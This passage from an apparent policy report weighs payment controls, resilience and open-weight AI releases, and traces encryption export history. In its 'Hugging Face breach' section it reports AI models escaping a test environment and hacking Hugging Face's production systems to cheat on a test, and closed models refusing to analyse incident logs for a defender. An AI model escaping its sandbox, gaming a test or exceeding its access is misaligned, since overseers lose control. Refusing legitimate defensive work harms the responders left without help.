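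All but a handful of the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days, but the sellers often came back. The researchers looked at what happened to their next order after an account disappeared.

| Next order to the same programme | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
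| No further successful purchase | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks, but the difference in outright stoppages was small. It was larger among software sellers, where purchases stopped after complaints about six of 16 accounts, compared with four of 32 for pharmacies. These samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

The sellers' own words are stronger evidence. A major software manufacturer had complained about all the programmes selling pirated software and pursued each new account they opened. A participant in a Russian-speaking forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, someone reported there that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues call the result a "decimation" of counterfeit software sales by credit card, although two programmes kept their accounts.

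Pharmacies were more profitable and faced less systematic complaints, so more of them survived, but surviving was still expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced out of a bank could lose that money, in many cases more than a million dollars. Some pharmacies screened customers more strictly to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away real customers. Software sellers tried other payment methods, including PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that payment pressure could also hamper services that knock websites offline for a fee.

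Payment controls worked the same way however the spammers sent their messages. A seller who switched botnets still needed a bank, and a seller who switched from Fable 5 to K3 to write the advertisements would need one too. Such controls are attractive once a model has spread mainly because regulators don't need to know which model the offender used or rely on its developer's help.

### Civitai

In 2025 payment processors put similar pressure on Civitai, a site where people share AI image models. The site had about 3 million registered users by late 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Many of its files are adapters, small add-ons that help an image model produce a particular style or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 adapters designed to imitate real people, about 15% of the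 items surveyed.

Users bought a site currency called Buzz, which they could spend on generating images or offer as a reward for fulfilling a request. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 of these requests and confirmed that 323 were for deepfakes of real people, mostly female celebrities. Some of these were for explicit images, which the site's rules prohibited.

Civitai (2025) says payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose its card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people. The card processor left anyway on 22 May, a day earlier than planned, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Within days the site banned all models of real people.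 Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that Civitai partly attributed this ban to new rules in the United States and Europe, so the processors were not solely responsible for it.

The loss of card payments hurt Civitai, and the number of users buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October Civitai turned a filtered version of the site into a separate platform that took cards and had no adult content. The main site kept its adult content and relied on other forms of payment. Civitai also announced plans for a network of independently run communities that no payment processor or government could shut down. By November 2026 it was checking model listings on civitai.com for mature content and running a second site, civitai.red, that shared the same model files, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

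Users had saved many of the banned models, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the 33,804 counted on Civitai, but we can't infer from it how much of the use moved, because any number of people can use one copy. The ban also didn't affect copies on users' own computers. It did make the models harder for newcomers to find. A rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted similar material under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

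### Objections

A payment processor can cut off a company without a court order. Civitai says it lost card payments because its processor disliked a category of business, not because of anything its users had done. Even *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020), which sees promise in using firms as enforcers, warns that a badly designed system would create a large area of "unaccountable authority".

Officials can also use pressure on intermediaries to get results that they could not legally get directly. In 2015 a US appeals court ordered Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off Backpage, a classified ads site.

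Regulation could answer part of this objection by requiring a published rule, evidence, notice and an appeal to somebody independent. The campaign against counterfeits had some of these features, since brand owners had to show that a shop was infringing their brand. But an appeal that takes months is little help to a small firm that has lost its income, and advance notice gives a fraudster time to move the money. A workable rule would probably allow immediate suspension in urgent cases, followed by a quick review.

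Intermediaries also have a strong incentive to block too much. Suppose a payment processor earns $3,000 a year from a merchant and would have to pay a $100,000 fine if the merchant broke the rules. The processor is better off dropping the merchant once the chance of a fine exceeds 3%, even though about 97 of every 100 merchants at that level of risk would never cause one.

404 Media reported that the payment company Stripe cut off WishTender, a gift-list site that is popular with sex workers but doesn't allow nudity. Stripe had also been processing payments for Civitai, so it blocked both too much and too little under the same policy. Much of the harm falls on lawful users. An advocate told 404 Media that sex workers who lose access to ordinary processors end up using services that take a far larger share of their income.

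If payment processors were liable only when they ignored specific evidence of misuse, they would have less incentive to drop whole industries, though misuse that nobody reports would continue. For Civitai, a rule against sexual images of real people without their consent would have left most of the adult content alone and been much easier to defend than a demand to remove all of it.

The most committed offenders can leave the card system. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) found over 24,400 items for sale on Silk Road, an anonymous online market that took payment in Bitcoin, around the time the software pirates were failing to make Bitcoin work. Bitcoin probably worked for Silk Road because its buyers would put up with special software and an unfamiliar currency to get what they wanted, while somebody who clicks on an advertisement for cheap software expects to pay by card.

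That dependence on casual customers makes payment controls a good fit for volume harms. Suppose a scam takes in $100,000 a month and spends $60,000 on commissions and other costs that vary with sales, plus $30,000 on fixed costs. If payment controls cut sales by 30%, the scam has $28,000 left after its variable costs, which is less than its fixed costs, so it starts losing money. A partial control could then close the scam entirely, although competitors might take its customers. The campaign against pirated software avoided much of that problem by targeting every seller.

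Someone planning to release a pathogen has no customers, so he doesn't need a merchant account. He may make only a few purchases, which look to a bank like those of any small laboratory. The campaigns against spam also relied on sellers offending repeatedly, because investigators had to buy from a shop, trace its bank and wait up to a month for the account to close. When one successful attempt is enough to cause the harm, the damage could be done before the first complaint. A company that sells laboratory materials knows what the customer has ordered, which a bank usually doesn't.

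## The case for resilience and open access

No developer can recall a published model, and banks have little leverage over an attacker who sells nothing. Some researchers therefore argue for resilience, meaning that policymakers should focus less on who holds a capability and more on protecting likely targets, such as hospitals, power grids and widely used software. Advocates of open access go further and see the wide spread of AI as a safeguard in itself, because it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands and gives defenders good tools. Many people hold both views, but the two can conflict. For example, a country that needs time to prepare may want the newest models to stay private for a while.

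### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email could be used for marketing or for phishing, which tricks someone into giving up a password. The information that distinguishes the two is in the attacker's own software, which the model can't access. A filter strict enough to block the phishing request would also block the marketing request. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email scanning, browser warnings and limits on what a stolen password can open, which work no matter who or what wrote the email.

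They also think nonproliferation makes a society more fragile. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread across many computers in the 2000s. A government that has relied on keeping model weights secret also has few other defenses when they leak.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the possible defences by when they act. In their account, harm follows a chain. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restriction works on development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and works on the rest:

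- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Against attacks on a power grid, it could mean agreements to prosecute attackers who live abroad.
- Defence lowers the chance that the use succeeds, for example through AI tools that detect intruders.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success, for example through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

Under this scheme, refusing a spammer a merchant account counts as avoidance, so resilience overlaps with the regulation of intermediaries. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to restriction, which they expect to weaken as training gets cheaper. They also note that restriction blocks good uses. For example, a model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

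### The adaptation window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also expects restriction to weaken as the cost of any fixed level of ability falls. A regulator who wants to keep novices from getting help with hacking a power grid would have to watch more people every year, with increasingly invasive methods. Toner suggests preparing during the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability. She calls this period an adaptation buffer, which is another name for the adaptation window.

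Anthropic found that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a window to use the model before anyone else could (Anthropic, 2026).

Once they had access, the defenders still had to get the flaws fixed. For each flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write and publish a fix. Until users install that fix, attackers can still exploit the flaw. Mythos made finding flaws much faster, but people still did most of the checking and fixing.

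The window closes when a comparable model becomes available without effective safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

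Defenders still had a head start after Kimi K3's weights came out in July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the model jointly with AISI on a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three harder simulated networks. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about seven months, and defenders outside the programme had less.

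AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models broke into a better-defended test network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach. Defenders now have to prepare for that ability while they are still working through the flaws that Mythos found.

Toner sees two ways to gain more time to prepare. Developers can delay open release of the most dangerous capabilities, which she supports as a limited measure. People can also start preparing earlier with better forecasting, for example from trials that test how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

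### What Glasswing fixed

Large organisations did well at fixing their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often patch their products quietly.

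Open-source software has fared much worse. Anyone can use it, and volunteers often maintain it. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, some without an independent check. It knew of fixes for 629 of these, or about 12%, and a published fix protects only the users who install it.

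Critics put the number of fixes even lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217, only 15 more than in early September. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this with the figure of 629 and found that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher figure also includes fixes that maintainers published without answering the report, so it is probably the better measure. Many of the reports were also recent, since it was only in October that Anthropic began offering scans to any open-source project that asked.

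The quality of the reports varies. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. But accurate reports can overwhelm a project too. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports for radare2, a code-analysis tool, at one in the morning, with no false positives. The project has one maintainer, who runs it as a hobby, and its policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

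It's hard to say how much safer all this has made anyone. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or perhaps defenders got to them first. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic's ledger only partly answers the second complaint, because it carries a coded fingerprint of each report that lets outsiders check the details only once they become public.

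Anthropic has since moved some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. That seems right, because by May there were already too few people to fix flaws, and a model that was better at finding them would mostly have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Open access as protection

Supporters of open access worry about who controls AI as well as who misuses it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and he distrusts plans that put the strongest AI under a single company or government. But in a January 2025 follow-up, he wrote that if liability rules proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power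 by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

Narayanan and Kapoor share the worry about concentrated power. They regard open releases as a way to build resilience, but recommend them only cautiously, because such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They think other measures, such as early-warning systems, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Toner's case for resilience doesn't depend on open releases.

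Other supporters, like Gomes, emphasize who would lose access. If Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, governments, universities and small companies would turn to Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Chinese models already make up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. The prediction is plausible while Chinese developers keep publishing weights, but it would be much weaker if Beijing restricted them too.

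Access to weights also spreads power less than it seems to. A downloaded copy protects its holder from a cut-off like the one in June, but the holder can get the next version of K3 only if Moonshot chooses to publish its weights.

Companies can oppose a ban on open models without wanting every model to be open. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* reported that both companies wanted regulators to focus on specific risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. A supporter of tiered release could accept most of these proposals. Both companies have commercial interests here, since Nvidia sells the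 chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an internal test environment and reached the open internet (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). The models had broken into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, attributed the incident to engineering mistakes.

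Hugging Face had more than 17,000 records of activity to analyse in its investigation. Commercial US models refused to process them because the records contained attack code and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company defended itself with an open model instead, Delangue told CBS. It ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*.

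The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder a defender during a real emergency. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that models lack the context to judge a request. Delangue runs a business that depends on open models, so his account warrants some care but not dismissal.

One case can't show how often this happens, whether open models help defenders more than attackers, or whether open weights are the only remedy. Anthropic had already set up a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, and similar access arranged in advance might have been enough. But a company that hasn't arranged it before a break-in may have to wait for approval while it is trying to respond.

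A rule against publishing models that can help make pathogens might not have covered GLM 5.2. But AISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time, so a rule aimed at hacking could have blocked the model that Hugging Face used. Neither rule would have prevented the breach, because it was carried out by closed models in their own developer's test environment.

### When defence is slow

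Resilience is weakest where attackers can use a new capability sooner than defenders can. Suppose a volunteer receives 372 valid reports, needs an hour to fix each flaw and has five hours a week to spare. The work would take 74 weeks, or about 17 months, while the window for Mythos lasted about seven months. An attacker may need only one flaw that the volunteer has not yet fixed.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 times as many attempts with DeepSeek's model for the same money. That model is worse at the task, and the simulations had no active defenders, so the extra attempts may not bring many more successes. Defenders can search for flaws just as cheaply, but they also have to pay to fix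 them.

The main reply is that AI can speed up the repairs too. Anthropic said customers of its security product had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But those customers were companies working on their own code. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at such places and to extend bug bounties beyond technology companies' products.

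Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at building resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can restrict a company with a single order. They think this is why restriction is so tempting. It is also an argument against relying on resilience, which won't protect people if nobody funds it.

In late October 2026, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people began to speak of "Black October", an early sign of how hard the transition could be. This led Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to reconsider his earlier support for open models. He noted that emergency responders were under strain, but thought this looked like "the system working" because more people and money were going into repairs.

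Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched like those in software. Toner's proposed preparations include stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection of outbreaks and vaccines that work against many strains. A government could buy masks within a seven-month window, but a new kind of vaccine usually takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the danger of bioterrorism predates AI, and that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work against attackers whether or not a model helped them. This is a good reason to build those controls now, but it doesn't show that they would be enough if AI greatly increased the number of people able to attempt an attack.

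Toner doubts that her strategy would work if AI advanced so fast that several new dangers arrived within a few years. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from such a loss of control speculative, and expect the same outside defences to help against it. Supporters of restriction can fairly answer that more time is worth having in all these cases, and Toner agrees, provided that governments use it to prepare.

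The choice between the three approaches depends largely on six practical questions.

| Question | Restrict before release | Regulate intermediaries | Build resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse a release? | No, so decide beforehand | Not the files, but firms can withdraw services | No, so prepare for it |
| Do product controls last? | Only while the developer keeps the weights | Yes, on hosted services | Not against determined attackers |
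| Does one non-compliant supplier matter? | Yes, it can be enough for a catastrophe | Less, if users still need other firms | Expect one, and build defences that hold anyway |
| Does hardware remain scarce? | Long enough to limit who can build the best models | Long enough that most users rent | Not for any fixed level of ability |
| Will intermediaries act? | Perhaps, but too late for some harms | Yes, if the law gives them good reason | Sometimes, as one defence among several |
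| Can many actors coordinate in time? | Doubtful, so rely on a few developers and governments | Only a few well-placed firms have to | They must, and governments have been slow |

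## Encryption and the attempt to control published code

The three approaches have in common the view that nobody can undo a release. The longest attempt to do so involved encryption, which scrambles information so that only the intended reader can recover it. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, although the instructions for it are short enough to print in a book.

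### Public-key encryption

Older ciphers used one secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two people had to exchange the key safely before they could write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which gives each person a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. A toy version starts from the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To send the number 4, the sender uses the public key (3, 33), computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the private key (7, 33), divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody has a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary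 computer when the primes have hundreds of digits.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already found an equivalent of RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but outsiders found the same method in 1977.

The American researchers published openly, and some officials wanted to stop them. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned their professional association that presenting such work could break arms export law, but Hellman gave his talk anyway.

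### Export limits and PGP

US law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker has to try.

| Key length | Possible keys | US export rule for ordinary software | First public break by trying keys |
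|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | Quick approval from 1992 | A French student needed about eight days in 1995 |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | From 1997, for companies that promised to build in police access | Volunteers' computers needed about 96 days in 1997, and a purpose-built machine cut this to 56 hours in 1998 |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | From 2000, after a one-time review | None |

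In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought strong public-key encryption to home computers. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and by the following year programmers in New Zealand and the Netherlands were helping to write the next version. The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

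The export rules became hard to defend once the same text existed on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code of several ciphers, but that exporting a disk with the same code required a licence. MIT Press then published PGP's source code as a book.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption to which the government would hold a spare key. The Clipper chip, meant for telephones, used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would split each chip's key in two and give each half to a different agency. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen.

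The Clipper chip failed within about three years. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the chip's strong cipher while blocking police access. The larger problem was that buying a Clipper phone was voluntary. Criminals and foreign customers had no reason to choose a phone that the US government could tap when PGP was free.

A compulsory scheme would have dealt with the lack of buyers, at least among people who obeyed the law. But it would have created a store of keys that foreign spy agencies would have wanted to steal.

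### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the paper describing it, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Bernstein sued, and a district court held that source code was speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

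According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the panel also objected that the licensing system gave officials unlimited discretion and guaranteed neither a prompt decision nor review by a judge. But the Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. It never issued another, so this well-known ruling that code is speech has no legal force.

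Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post an encryption program online, but export rules required a licence for almost every destination (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). The district court ruled that source code was not expressive enough to be protected as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules, which the government had already relaxed, were constitutional.

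The new rules of January 2000 let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after one review. They also let anyone post open source code after notifying the government. The lawsuits added to the pressure for this change, as did American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors.

### What the controls achieved

Determined users could get strong encryption throughout the attempt to control it. PGP was available abroad from 1991 onward, and a 1999 survey led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers.

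The controls had much more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad, so most foreign users of the early commercial web had weak encryption from about 1995 to 2000. Five years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the controls delayed strong encryption for these users, but it may be too low because some companies left encryption out of their products.

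Adoption of encryption remained slow after the controls ended. WhatsApp didn't finish encrypting its users' messages by default until 2016, and encrypted connections didn't reach half of page loads in Firefox until early 2017. One reason was that the software was hard to use. In the late 1990s, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only four succeeded.

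In the earlier formula's terms, coverage was high among ordinary buyers, but substitution was nearly complete among people with something serious to hide. This was a poor result for a policy meant to stop terrorists, though an intelligence agency that wanted to read large amounts of ordinary foreign traffic may have considered it a success.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the policy

Before a browser and a website exchange anything private, they agree on a cipher that both support. Many websites still accepted weak "export-grade" ciphers long after 2000, because removing them might have cut off users with old software. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker on the network push a modern browser into using these weak ciphers.

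FREAK affected more than a third of the secure web servers that browsers trusted, including one that served the NSA's website. Breaking an export-grade RSA key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. After a week of preparatory computing on one set of common settings, the researchers could break an individual connection that used those settings in about a minute.

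There is little public evidence that criminals used either flaw on a large scale. But the weak encryption that governments had asked for abroad still exposed their own citizens 15 years after the rules changed. Any weakness that a state requires in a widely used product could last as long, because somebody has to find and replace every old version.

### Apple, the FBI and the British government

Once strong encryption was legal and common, governments turned to the companies that build it into products. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone delaying the guesses or erasing its data. The company refused, arguing that other authorities would demand the same tool. In March the FBI got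 into the phone with outside help and dropped the request, so no appeals court ruled on whether the government could compel a company to do this.

Britain gave Apple a technical capability notice, a legal order to keep the ability to help investigators. The order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's cloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read it. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. The government refused to say whether the notice existed until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

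Two days after the ruling, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026)). The notice therefore removed one company's product in one country. It could still help the police a great deal, since most suspects probably use whatever their phone offers. According to Martin, GCHQ officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew police could get access. Alternatives do exist, and Schneier and colleagues counted 546 encryption products from outside the United States in 2016.

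### Criminal phone networks

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, mostly to criminals, for about €1,500 per six months, and had about 60,000 users. In 2020 French police got into the network through its servers in France and put software on the phones that copied messages before the phones encrypted them. The police read the messages for more than two months before EncroChat noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. By June 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 resulting arrests worldwide.

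The FBI secretly ran its own phone network, ANOM. An informant sold the phones to criminal distributors, and a hidden copy of every message went to the police. After European police broke into another network, Sky ECC, in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users tripled to about 9,000. The FBI and its partners had collected 27 million messages by the time they ended the operation that June and announced more than 800 arrests.

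So some criminals do switch, and in this case switching exposed them to the police. The operations depended on criminals paying a supplier that investigators could infiltrate, not on breaking the ciphers. They also intruded on everyone who used the networks, and defence lawyers in several countries have challenged the evidence for that reason. Investigators could likewise infiltrate a service that sells altered AI models to fraudsters, but this method would not work against a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own machine.

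### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could require messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Critics called it Chat Control. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, the Council, which represents the member states, switched to supporting voluntary scanning in November 2025 after failing to reach a deal for more than three years.

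A temporary EU law that permitted voluntary scanning of communications lapsed on 3 April 2026. On 23 July the Council approved a replacement that runs until April 2028 (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The replacement excludes all communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the recipient hold the keys.

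Negotiators had also provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But the German Bar Association warned in early December that a new draft from the Irish presidency of the Council drops the explicit protection for encryption. It fears this would allow companies to scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the Parliament wants mandatory searches aimed at suspects instead of general voluntary scanning. The talks are due to end on 8 December, and Reuter considers a deal far from certain.

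Scanning on the device would leave the cipher intact but let a company see what users send. It would work only in apps whose makers take part, and someone who wanted to avoid it could use an open-source messenger.

### Whether weights are speech

A US law that required a licence to publish model weights would revive the question that Bernstein's case left open. Rozenshtein argues that weights are not generally speech, because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even a skilled engineer can't read billions of numbers, and weights are mainly used to make a machine do something. He would still protect research papers and the source code behind a model. He also accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, but most people use hosted models and never need the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing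 the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, takes the opposite position on model outputs. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. This argument doesn't settle whether the weights are protected, but a court that accepted it might see a ban on publishing them as a restriction on everything the model could produce. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It accepts that the First Amendment has some bearing on weights and outputs but suggests that safety laws can be constitutional.

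Even if courts accepted that weights are speech, they could still allow limits on distributing them. In 2001 another appeals court treated a program for decoding DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A licensing requirement is harder to defend than such an order because it stops people from publishing before anyone has shown that they did something wrong. The courts have yet to decide whether weights are speech and, if so, how much danger the government would have to prove before it could block their publication.

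*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the answer. The 1999 ruling suggests that these would be clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick review by a judge. They would also protect developers from an official who simply dislikes them, though a short deadline could leave too little time to test a model properly.

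### What carries over to model weights

Model weights are much larger than encryption software, which makes them less convenient to copy but won't stop people from copying a model they want. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, while K3 would fill about a million of them, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download K3 in about 35 hours.

A bigger difference between PGP and K3 is the computing power they need. PGP ran on a home computer in 1991, so people who had downloaded it could use it without any company's permission, whereas most K3 users rent their hardware. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Models small enough to run on a laptop are much more like PGP.

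Weights are also harder to recreate than a cipher's code. A good programmer who has read a paper on a cipher can write a working version, which is why controlling the code achieved so little once the ideas were public. Rebuilding K3 from its technical report would take a large amount of data and computing power. Holding back weights should therefore delay a capability longer than holding back code did, unless a rival has already trained a similar model.

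AI models also go out of date much faster than encryption standards. The main US encryption standard dates from 2001 and is still in wide use, whereas K3's successor appeared within about four months. A government that can't recall one model may still be able to stop the next, and the old one becomes less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Obsolescence helps much less with pathogens, because an old model's advice on making one keeps working.

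The encryption disputes show that pursuing a publisher doesn't reverse a release. PGP kept improving and spreading during the three years that US officials investigated Zimmermann. The disputes are weaker evidence about restriction before publication, because the main ideas were already public when the government tried to contain them. The closest example of early restriction is GCHQ, which kept its method completely secret but gained only four years before others found it. Closed AI models have been only months ahead of open ones in hacking skills.

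## Drones and controls built into the product

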